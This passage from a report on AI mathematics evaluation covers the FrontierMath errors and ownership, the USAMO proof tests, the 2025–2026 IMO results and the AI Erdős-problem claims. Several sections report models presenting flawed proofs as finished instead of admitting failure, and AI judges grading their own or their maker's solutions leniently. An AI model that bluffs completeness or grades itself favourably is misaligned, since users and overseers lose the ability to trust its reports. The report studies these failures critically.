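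The failures are better evidence against wholesale memorisation. GPT-5.4 Pro got 21 of the 28 Tier 4 problems wrong even though OpenAI had the solutions, which would be unlikely if the model had memorised them. Further evidence is that GPT-5.2 Pro, after solving a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, also solved a harder version he suggested.

These tests concern later models, so they can't settle what happened with o3. A clean holdout result also doesn't mean that a model solved each problem in the way its author intended. Combinatorialist Jay Pantone judged the solutions to his two problems valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he had not planned for. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Epoch allows models to look up papers, but this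 was still a form of data contamination, unrelated to OpenAI's file.

### Errors in two problems out of five

On 11 May 2026 Epoch posted a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the benchmark's main page. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid. People then checked the problems thoroughly, and the final count was higher. On 12 June Epoch released a second version:

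| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The corrections and removals affected 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%. In 2024 Epoch had estimated an error rate of about one in twenty, which it compared to the error rate in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled images. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, applies that comparison to the 42%, but Epoch made it about the 2024 estimate.

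The grading method probably helped so many errors survive. When a program checks only the final answer, a mistake in the answer key looks like a mistake by the model. No model that Epoch tested for the November 2024 launch solved more than 2% of the problems, so a disagreement with the key would have surprised nobody. Disagreements became useful for finding errors only once models were right more often than not. By January 2026 this had started to happen. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch found a fault in the grading of one Tier 4 problem and in the statement of another, and it had to raise the scores of several models.

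Secrecy probably made matters worse. Users of a public benchmark can find its mistakes and complain, whereas the people who wrote FrontierMath's problems had agreed not to circulate them. But errors can also persist in public problems. One of the ten public problems from Tiers 1–3 had an error in its statement that Epoch corrected only in January 2026, although several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written. At the Leipzig workshop, contributors could read all of one another's questions, but an AI review still flagged 16 possible mathematical issues, and Stump and colleagues revised 12 statements and dropped three questions as a result. Research-level questions with a single checkable answer are evidently hard to write correctly, even for experts.

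### Scores on the corrected problems

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores rose "across the board" while the ranking of models stayed similar. The size of the change is less certain. Digital Applied, which compiled figures from several sources, gives GPT-5.5 about 35% on the old Tier 4 (17 of 48 problems) and 72.5% on the new one (about 29 of 41). Epoch corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems, so the corrections could explain the whole rise only if the model got nearly all of them right. Different settings or ordinary variation between runs may have contributed. In the same figures, Google's AI co-mathematician rose from 48% to 75.6%. It stayed ahead of GPT-5.5, but its lead shrank from 13 points to 3, so the gaps between models can change a lot even when their ranking stays the same.

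OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored higher after the answer key was corrected, which also bears on the old suspicion that models had been trained on the answers. A model that had memorised the original key would have reproduced its mistakes and lost marks when they were corrected.

Some earlier conclusions about the limits of AI now look doubtful. In October 2025 an Epoch researcher ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and pooled the results with those of many other models. Together, the models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that they would not pass 70% however many times they were run. If about a third of the problems had fatal errors, even a perfect mathematician might have scored only about 70%.

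Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected benchmark in June 2026, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. In September OpenAI reported 97.6% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra, or 40 of the 41 remaining private problems, and said that the model "saturates" the test. OpenAI can't have graded all the answers alone unless its access had changed, because the 41 problems must include some that Epoch had withheld from it. Epoch AI's *AI in math* independently put Astra first in mathematics that month, with a record 170 on an index that combines several mathematical benchmarks.

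The size of Astra's lead is much less certain. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that the company had changed its rivals' figures after publication. Claude Fable 5.1 had 87.8% in the first copy, 78% about three hours later and 83% the next day, while Astra's score did not change. OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 83% to 80.5% and then recovered. A spokesperson told Forlini that evaluations usually vary by a few points and that the company had made fixes so that the figures reflected its "best estimate of available model performance". OpenAI has since restored the 87.8%. On 41 problems, Fable 5.1's drop and recovery represent four correct answers. Astra's remaining lead is also four answers, too few to establish much about which model is better at mathematics.

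### Ownership and disclosure since 2025

OpenAI commissioned Tier 4, as it had the original set. Epoch has described ownership by the client as typical of commissioned work, but in announcing Tier 4 scores it has specified who can see the problems but not who owns them. Three of the announcements compared scores on the two groups of problems. All three stated how many solutions OpenAI had, and two also stated that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath. Epoch has also disclosed that xAI paid for one evaluation and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funded Epoch's evaluation work. Epoch has therefore largely kept its promise to tell the public about sponsors and access without being asked.

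The other half of the promise was to tell contributors before they took part. There is less evidence that this happened, but Epoch announced in January 2025 that OpenAI was paying for a harder set, so mathematicians who joined later could at least have found out about the funding.

In July 2026 Epoch AI launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved problems, on different terms. Epoch's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch alone owns the collection and developed it independently. Because the problems are unsolved, there are no solutions to leak. Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed answer works, and Epoch sells access to the verifiers to anyone who wants it. OpenAI was the only buyer at launch. Buyers can check as many attempts as they like, while others have to email a solution to Epoch and wait, so paying still brings a practical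 advantage. Unlike in 2024, OpenAI's competitors can buy the same access, and Epoch named its customer from the start.

Epoch went further with a test it announced in September, in which a model has to prove or disprove 68 unsolved problems in Lean. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them from the many hundreds that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI complains that AI companies have disclosed little about how they obtained their best results. Epoch published the problems and all the code, and gave each model one attempt per problem with $300 of computing. A model that finds a correct argument but can't formalise it within the budget gets no credit. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more. Epoch reported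 those separately from the score, and put the cost of all attempts at more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

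## Contest results and the 2025 Olympiad announcements

Mathematics contests avoid two of FrontierMath's weaknesses. Their organisers write new problems every year, and no AI company owns the questions or sees them early. The hardest contests also require full proofs, not just final answers. In March 2025 the leading models did very badly on one such contest. Four months later OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The objections that followed were mostly about how the companies had run, described and announced the test.

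### Proofs on a fresh paper

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) sets six proof problems over two days. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave leading models the March 2025 problems within hours of their release. Each model attempted every problem four times, with instructions not to skip steps. The researchers removed the models' names and preliminary reasoning, then gave the solutions to four judges, all of whom had represented their country at the IMO or reached the last stage of selection for its team. Two judges independently marked each solution out of 7. The USAMO publishes no marking scheme, so the judges wrote one for each problem, based on solutions from an online forum that they had checked.

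None of the six models tested in this first round earned 5% of the 42 available points. They had done far better when only the final answer counted. OpenAI's o1, for example, had averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME. On this test, o1-pro, a version of o1 that uses more computing, averaged 1.2 points, or 3%, and its 24 solutions cost $228.

The judges recorded the first serious mistake in each failed solution. Flawed logic was the most common kind. Models drew conclusions without justifying them, or called a step trivial when the whole proof depended on it. They also checked a few small cases and assumed that the pattern continued, which often works when only the final answer is graded. Their algebra and arithmetic were generally good. Some mistakes seemed to come from training on final-answer problems. In Problem 5, the task was to find every positive integer with a certain property, and the model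 QwQ correctly found that all even numbers qualify. It then concluded that the answer had to be a single integer and gave 2 as its boxed final answer.

People who fail an olympiad problem usually know that they have failed, but the models almost always presented a finished proof. Petrov and colleagues eventually tested eleven models and collected 264 solutions. The only exceptions they mention are two attempts at Problem 2 in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous argument.

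### How much leaked problems explain

The low scores seemed to confirm an old suspicion that models did well on published contests because of data contamination. In *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, Davis and Marcus (2025) pointed out that the models failed on the March contest problems, which were only hours old and so had virtually no chance of having leaked into the training data. Ernest Davis is a computer scientist at New York University, and Gary Marcus had been among the harshest critics of the o3 announcement.

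The USAMO test differed from the usual benchmarks both in using new problems and in requiring proofs, so the low scores alone can't show which difference caused them.

*MathArena* (2025) tests models on contests as soon as the problems come out, including contests that ask only for final answers. It found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, so leakage was inflating some scores. But the best models still did impressively on SMT 2025, a harder contest published well after those models were released.

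Google DeepMind researchers later made a larger comparison. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 400 olympiad-style problems with short answers and 30 advanced problems that required full proofs, which human experts marked.

| Model | Short answers | Full proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 17.6% |
| o4-mini | 67.9% | 11.4% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 20.5% |
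| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 3.8% |

Difficulty explains little of this gap. By the researchers' ratings, the short-answer set divides fairly evenly into easy, medium and hard olympiad problems, with only 30 below olympiad level, and the 30 proof problems make up five complete olympiad papers. The researchers had also reworded the old problems in the short-answer set, or changed their numbers, so that models could not rely on memorised answers. Every model did worse on the altered versions, which is further evidence of leakage, but the four in the table still answered more than 60% of them correctly. Scores fell much more when the models had to write proofs than when familiar problems were altered.

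Scores on the March 2025 paper rose quickly as new models came out. Petrov and colleagues later recorded 19% for o4-mini, 22% for o3, 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30% for a May version of DeepSeek's R1, with most of the points coming from the two easiest problems. The paper had been public for two months when DeepSeek released that version, so leakage into the training data may have raised its score. The May version earned full marks in all four attempts at Problem 1, where its predecessor had averaged half a point.

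The 2026 USAMO was a cleaner test. MathArena, which ETH Zurich runs, gave it to current models in March 2026, shortly after the contest, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95%, or 40 of the 42 points, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 47%. Three AI models marked the solutions, so the scores call for some caution. When Petrov and colleagues tried AI judges on the 2025 solutions, OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own work 19.5 points where people had given 0.9, and o4-mini favoured solutions by OpenAI's models. But even the most generous of those judges gave no model more than 57%, so lenient marking is unlikely to explain a score of 95%. Leakage can't explain it either, because the problems were new.

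Davis and Marcus had put more weight on the models' failure to indicate when they could not solve a problem. Another example soon followed when Lucas Nestler, an AI researcher, accused Petrov's team of faking its results and posted as evidence a proof of Problem 2 by o3 that was also wrong. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, made the more serious objection that better prompts would produce better answers. Davis and Marcus replied that people who believed this had to demonstrate it, and that human contestants need no coaxing to think hard.

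Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a harness in which a model drafts a proof, checks it for errors and revises it. With this harness, three publicly available models each solved five of the six problems from the July IMO. The same models had scored between 21% and 38% when they chose the best of many attempts instead. The harness helped much less on 18 new problems written by IMO medallists, where Luong and colleagues found that it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 15.9% to 17.5%.

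### Two gold-level scores

The 2025 IMO took place on Australia's Sunshine Coast, with 630 contestants. According to The Sizzle, an Australian newsletter, it was the first IMO to invite AI companies to try the problems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a system had solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, scoring 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Prediction markets had considered this unlikely. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, recalled in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that he had too.

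*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reprints the statements in which the two companies described their tests.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| System | Unnamed experimental language model | Advanced version of Gemini Deep Think |
| Graders | Three former IMO medallists, who had to agree | IMO coordinators, the contest's own graders |
| Conditions | Two sessions of 4.5 hours, no tools or internet | Same time limit, no tools or internet |
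| Preparation | "General-purpose" training methods, curated mathematical data | Extra training on proofs, a collection of good solutions, general hints on IMO problems |
| Attempts | Not disclosed | Several lines of reasoning in parallel, number not disclosed |
| Computing | Hours of reasoning, amount not disclosed | Extra thinking time, amount not disclosed |
| Announcement | Saturday 19 July | Monday 21 July |
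| Outside access | None for several months | Selected testers first, then subscribers |

OpenAI stressed that its system was not built for the IMO, although Noam Brown, a researcher on the team, acknowledged that it had trained on high-quality mathematical data. Google disclosed more about its preparation, and some of the details make its result look more specialised. It had also built its own olympiad-style benchmarks, which Luong and colleagues credit with "a crucial role" in reaching the gold-level score. Practising on past papers is normal for a contestant, but Google also reported that its gold-level model scored 66% on the advanced proof benchmark, against 23% for the best model from any other company. Tuning to the test makes that comparison less reliable.

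The marking was critical because each company's total of 35 required full marks on all five solved problems, and losing one point would have meant silver. In an online exchange in June (Myers and Buzzard, 2025), Joseph Myers had argued that a proper comparison with students needed the IMO's own marking schemes, which are not public. He wrote that developers who wanted an independent assessment should already have been arranging for coordinators to mark their work.

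OpenAI had not done this, but it posted its proofs, so anyone could check them. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found no logical gap in either company's five solutions, though OpenAI's were hard to follow. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold* (2025), Marcus and Davis noted that OpenAI's answer to the geometry problem ran to more than 300 lines of algebra, while Google's used a classical geometric argument.

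Google's claim to official status also drew objections. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that IMO coordinators and experts had "officially graded and certified" its results. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the 35 points and said that graders had found the solutions clear and precise. But *IMO 2025* (sragavan99, 2025), a blog post by someone who helped set and grade that year's problems, called any claim of official grading a misrepresentation "at best". The blogger argued that asking a couple of coordinators to verify some solutions is very different from submitting them through channels that all the responsible officials have endorsed.

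Dolinar's endorsement also had limits. Marcus and Davis wrote that Google's system had run under the IMO's supervision, which is hard to reconcile with another statement by Dolinar. *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a Scientific American article by the mathematician Emily Riehl, quotes him as saying that the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computing used, any human involvement and whether the results could be reproduced. Google therefore had better outside confirmation that its proofs were correct, but neither company had outside confirmation of how its system had produced them.

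### The dispute over timing

OpenAI published its result at about 6 p.m. Australian time on the Saturday, after the award ceremony and before the closing party. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reports that Harmonic, a start-up that had also tried the problems, revealed the next day that the IMO Board had asked it and other leading AI companies to wait until 28 July. According to Mikhail Samin, who publicised the complaints against OpenAI, companies cooperating with the IMO had agreed to that date at meetings on 16 July. A coordinator told him that the jury and graders generally thought OpenAI's announcement "rude and inappropriate", according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a LessWrong discussion.

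Brown gave OpenAI's side. About two months before the contest, the IMO emailed the company about taking part in a version of the test written in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language, and nobody offered it an alternative. Before the announcement, Brown spoke to an IMO board member, who asked him to wait until after the ceremony, and OpenAI waited. "At no point did anyone request that we announce later than that," Brown wrote in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

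These accounts are mostly compatible. OpenAI was not at the 16 July meetings and may well not have known about the later date. Someone involved told Samin that the IMO would probably have included OpenAI if asked, so any ignorance was partly the company's own doing. It is still odd that a board member gave Brown a much earlier time when the same board had asked other companies to wait until 28 July. Samin's first report, that OpenAI published before the closing ceremony, appears to be wrong.

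Google had delayed its announcement at the board's request. It received permission to announce on the Monday, a week before the agreed date, while Harmonic planned to keep to the 28th. For sragavan99, the harm went beyond timing, because media coverage of the contest had shifted from the students' achievements to AI.

### Tao on test conditions

Terence Tao, who won an IMO gold medal himself, declined to comment on any company's self-reported contest result unless it had disclosed its method beforehand. In a thread on the social network Mastodon, Tao argued that an AI tool's ability isn't a single quantity. It can vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and help the tool receives and on how people report the results. He asked readers to imagine an IMO team of six students and its leader, often a professional mathematician, and then to change the rules. The leader might:

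- give the students days for each question, or put them in a machine that fits months of thought into four and a half hours;
- rewrite the questions in a form that the students find easier;
- allow calculators, algebra software, proof checkers, textbooks or internet searches;
- let all six work on a problem together and share their dead ends;
- suggest promising approaches and steer students away from bad ones;
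- collect six solutions to each problem and submit only the best;
- withdraw the team without telling anyone if no solution is good enough.

The students would still have written every proof, but Tao thought that a team that might not always reach bronze under normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of these modified rules.

Selecting the best of several students' solutions can greatly improve a result. Suppose each student has an even chance of solving each of five problems. One student working alone solves all five about 3% of the time. If six such students work independently and their leader can recognise a correct solution, the team solves all five about 92% of the time.

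Some of Tao's changes apply to real AI results. In 2024 Google's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six IMO problems, but people had first translated the questions into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. Google's 2025 system read the original questions and kept to the time limit, but it was given general hints and used parallel reasoning. Neither Google nor OpenAI revealed whether it had chosen among finished solutions. A silent withdrawal would be the hardest change to detect. OpenAI had made no arrangement with the IMO, so it could have said nothing if its model had failed.

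Marcus and Davis read the thread as a refusal to acknowledge OpenAI's result. Tao added a note that his comments were "not specific to any single result".

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's objections but considers them relevant mainly to comparisons between models. It argues that almost any ordinary high-school student would still score zero if given extra time, teammates and a choice of solutions, and that AI can also run many copies in parallel outside a contest. This is a good answer to the question of whether AI could write olympiad proofs at all, but it is less useful for judging whether the system was as good as a human medallist, what its solutions cost, or how often it would succeed again.

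### Five moderate problems and a very hard one

Epoch AI concluded that the gold medals revealed little about whether AI could handle harder mathematics, because most of the 2025 problems were relatively easy. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of IMO problems on a scale where 50 means "brutal". He rated the first five problems that year at 25 or below and the sixth at 50. Only one other IMO since 2000 had included so many problems at the easier end. In 2024 AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40, and in May 2025 Google had announced that Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30.

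Publicly available models had also done better than some accounts suggested. Riehl wrote that none of the five models in MathArena's parallel test had produced a completely correct solution, but according to Epoch AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved Problem 3 in at least one of four tries, although each try was the best of 32 attempts. It averaged 13 points on the whole exam, well short of a bronze medal.

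Epoch AI considered reliability the real advance. The companies' systems could submit only one solution to each problem, and all five solutions were sound. That is impressive for proofs in ordinary language, though how impressive depends partly on how many attempts were discarded before each submission.

Only six students earned full marks on Problem 6. OpenAI's model submitted no solution, and Wei said that it "knew" it didn't have a correct one. If so, it met what Davis and Marcus had described in April as the important challenge, which was to get models to give up on problems they couldn't solve. The evidence for this was one problem and the company's description.

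### A controlled test in 2026

The July 2026 IMO in Shanghai addressed several of the complaints about procedure. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported that companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit solutions within a time limit. The Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions.

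RedNote's model scored 42 out of 42, and Huawei announced the same score for its system, Celia. Seven of the 666 students matched them. Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that RedNote's model, dots-note-3.0, was the lightest of three in its family. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the questions to four other AI models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and announced that all four got full marks. His test was outside the official process. But RedNote's result is hard to dismiss on the grounds critics had raised the year before, because the problems were new, the contest's organisers set the conditions, and someone outside the company marked the answers.

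### Contest problems and research

Even a perfect olympiad score leaves open how much olympiad problems have in common with mathematical research. Riehl, of Johns Hopkins University, wrote in August 2025 that an olympiad lasts nine hours, while a problem at the frontier of research can take nine years. She quoted Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an IMO gold medal and found himself "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". In a post that Willison (2025) quoted, the mathematician Daniel Litt wrote that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt thought that AI still had trouble with long-term planning and consistency, and that research offered it unclear rewards and too little training data.

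Riehl had also used chatbots in her own field, higher-dimensional category theory. She found them usually right about standard topics and "subtly wrong at the cutting edge". Every model she tried made the same mistake of applying a fact about ordinary categories to a certain infinite-dimensional kind. Experts could see the error, but the surrounding argument was fluent and clear. She therefore wanted AI companies to supply formal proofs. Harmonic had done so for five of the 2025 problems, and ByteDance's formal system had solved four. Both systems needed specially written versions of the questions and took days to answer them.

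OpenAI's researchers had offered their answer in July, before Riehl's article appeared, when Wei pointed to how long the problems take people to solve. He estimated that the best human solvers need about 0.1 minutes for a GSM8K problem, 1 minute for one from MATH, 10 for the AIME and 100 for the IMO. Each step is a tenfold increase, and only three more would reach a problem that takes a mathematician ten months of full-time work. These estimates don't show that the next steps will be as manageable as the earlier ones, since a longer research project also involves deciding what to try and noticing when the question needs changing.

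Brown also said that OpenAI's team had found general techniques for tasks whose results are hard to verify, and that olympiad proofs were a good test because experts can take hours to grade them. He expected AI to contribute substantially to scientific discovery soon. His colleague Sébastien Bubeck called the result a possible "moon-landing moment". Marcus and Davis found that comparison preposterous for a score that 26 students had beaten, and complained that OpenAI had published too little about its techniques for anyone to judge whether they would work elsewhere.

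The optimists were closer to the truth about the pace of progress. An expert cited in Reuters' *Google and OpenAI's AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* thought AI was less than a year from helping to solve open problems. Marcus and Davis dismissed as "pure fantasy" a forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year. AI has since proved major theorems. But Riehl's distinction also concerned what counts as evidence. An olympiad contestant knows that every problem has a solution and that a well-prepared teenager can find it in one sitting. Researchers don't have that assurance, so a company that wanted to show its models could do research had to test them on problems nobody had solved.

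## Claims to have solved Erdős problems, October 2025 to early 2026

The most convenient source of such problems was a website run by Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions, mostly about whole numbers, sets and networks, and offered prizes for many of them, from $10 to thousands of dollars. They were scattered through his papers and letters until Bloom began listing them online in 2023, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems on the list, but other people had already published those solutions. By January 2026, AI systems had also produced a few solutions that nobody could find in print, mostly to obscure problems and by known methods.

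### What "open" means on Bloom's site

Bloom marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution. By December 2025, he stated in a disclaimer that this status "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website" and that he might have missed relevant literature. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study by Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), quotes a rule of thumb that "open" means at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one.

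Such searches can easily fail, because a paper can settle an Erdős problem without mentioning Erdős. The answer to Problem 1089 was in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an open problem. In the 20 months before September 2025, 111 problems on the list went from open to solved, and some of the solutions were already years old.

### The October 2025 claim

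The episode began when the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney typed an open Erdős problem into ChatGPT, which pointed him to a paper that solved it, according to Scientific American. He and Mark Sellke, who was on leave from academia to work at OpenAI, then used it to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

Sellke described the ten problems on X as "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, claimed much more, writing that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" that had "all been open for decades". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers that he hadn't known about. He explained that an open status means only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it", according to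 Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode "embarrassing". The Decoder reported that Weil deleted his post and the researchers admitted their mistake.

To "find" a solution can mean to devise it or to locate it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had used the same verb in a post that, according to Marcus, 100,000 people viewed. The ambiguity might excuse a careless reader but not Weil, because "previously unsolved" was false. Some critics also overstated their case. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But GPT-5 had supplied references, and OpenAI's staff, not the model, had misattributed the solutions.

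Finding the papers was still an achievement. Mathematicians in different fields may describe the same idea in different words, so an ordinary keyword search can miss relevant work. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a paper to which Bubeck contributed, argues that the model avoids this problem by focusing on the underlying concept. Terence Tao also considered literature searches and similar tedious work the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. Between October 2025 and early 2026, AI tools helped to get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly through literature search. That was nearly as many as in the previous 20 months, although the publicity had also brought many more people to the site.

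### Problem 333 and Problem 728

In December 2025, two friends in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, began giving GPT-5.2 batches of open Erdős problems. Barreto was a Cambridge undergraduate, and Price had studied some mathematics before leaving college. The model made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier.

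On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333. He believed it was the first open Erdős problem that a language model had solved fully autonomously. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto said that he had now "fallen for this twice" and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

Their next candidate, Problem 728, shows how much mathematicians have to check before they can say what an AI system has done. The problem concerns factorials, where *n*! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. It asks how far *a* + *b* can exceed *n* if

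*a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!

Mathematicians first had to decide what Erdős had meant. Without further conditions the question is trivial, because if *a* = *n*, both expressions equal *n*! × *b*! and the excess can be as large as anyone likes. On 4 January 2026, Barreto announced a proof that settled one version. GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied the argument, and Harmonic's system Aristotle had formalized it in Lean. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) recounts that users of the site's forum judged the proof a partial result because it didn't settle the version they thought Erdős had intended.

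Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version. By 6 January Aristotle had produced a second formal proof. This proof requires *a* and *b* to be smaller than *n* by at least a fixed proportion, which rules out the trivial solutions. It shows that the excess can still be close to any chosen multiple of log *n* for infinitely many *n*.

Some forum users thought the second proof relied on a person's mathematical observation, which would have made it joint work. Barreto explained that it didn't, and Tao vouched for him. Tao described the problem as solved "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on the first attempt. The qualification "more or less" is fair because people had worked out the right question, though they had not supplied any step of the proof.

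KoishiChan, a user who had often found earlier solutions to problems AI had supposedly solved, then searched the literature for a solution to this one and found none. Tao thought the faulty wording helped explain this, because nobody had reconstructed the intended question until a few months earlier.

The remaining question was whether the method was new. The proof turns the problem into one about the number of ways to choose *m* objects from 2*m*. Ernst Kummer proved in the 19th century that a prime *p* divides this number exactly as many times as there are carries when *m* is added to itself in base *p*. For *m* = 3, the binary sum 11 + 11 = 110 has two carries, and the number of ways to choose 3 objects from 6 is 20, which is divisible by 2 exactly twice. A suitable *m* must produce enough carries for every small prime and must not lie just below a multiple of an unusually high power of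 a small prime. The proof counts the numbers between *M* and 2*M* that fail either condition and shows that they can't fill the range, so at least one suitable *m* exists.

Carl Pomerance had already used Kummer's theorem to study the same quantity. When forum users asked him about the AI's proof, he replied that he could probably get a similar result by modifying his earlier argument, with the help of a lemma identical to one in that proof. He soon wrote this up. The solution to Problem 728 was therefore new, but its method was familiar. Barreto stressed that this solution and three others he had helped obtain closely followed earlier human arguments.

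### Thirteen useful answers from 700 problems

Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematical research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 Erdős problems then marked open. After checking its own work, Aletheia returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them, finding 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Of those 63, 50 answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask.

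The first published version of the study sorted the other 13 as follows:

| Category | What happened | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| New solution | Aletheia found the first known solution | 652, 1051 |
| Partial solution | Aletheia was the first to solve one part of a problem with several parts | 654, 935, 1040 |
| Rediscovery | Aletheia worked out a solution, and people later found an earlier one in print | 397, 659, 1089 |
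| Existing paper found | Aletheia identified a published solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

How reliably a solution can be called new depends on the literature search. Before their final checks, Feng and colleagues had counted nine new full or partial solutions. They cut the number to five as they and outside experts found earlier work or problems with the questions. Quanta Magazine later put the number at four.

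It is hard to establish that a model rediscovered a solution independently. The team read Aletheia's reasoning logs to make sure that it hadn't copied a published solution, but the model could have reproduced one from its training data without credit. This is another form of data contamination, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". The counterexample for Problem 397 carries this risk because the problem turned out to be a variant of one from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

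Aletheia often misread questions by choosing the wrong meaning of a technical term, because nobody had given it the conventions of Bloom's site. In other cases, the site or Erdős had misstated the problem. Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial version of Problem 75 that the site had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts said that Erdős had misstated the problem there. Lean can't detect such a mistake or show that someone published the result decades ago.

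The team judged that none of the five new solutions deserved a research paper of its own, and that the right expert could easily have found any of them. Problem 1051 was the most interesting, and mathematicians worked with Aletheia and Gemini Deep Think to generalise its solution in a full paper.

### Success rates and unreported failures

Aletheia produced useful answers to 13 of the 700 problems (1.9%), and five of these (0.7% of the total) were new full or partial solutions. The people checking its work graded 200 answers that Aletheia had approved, so they had to read about 15 for each useful answer and 40 for each new one.

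Other attempts had similar success rates. Tao (2026) put the true success rate of AI tools on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two". His estimate drew on a database where Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven record both failed and successful attempts. The website that hosts it, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, has separate labels for partial progress, unverified solutions and already known results. With more than 600 problems open, that rate would give roughly six to 12 solutions. Tao considered that an impressive number, but said nearly all were solutions to easier problems and that the median Erdős problem was still out of reach.

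He also explained that such figures were rare because people and companies have little reason to announce that their AI tool made no progress on a problem, and announcements of failure are less likely to spread. Anyone following the subject on social media therefore sees mostly successes.

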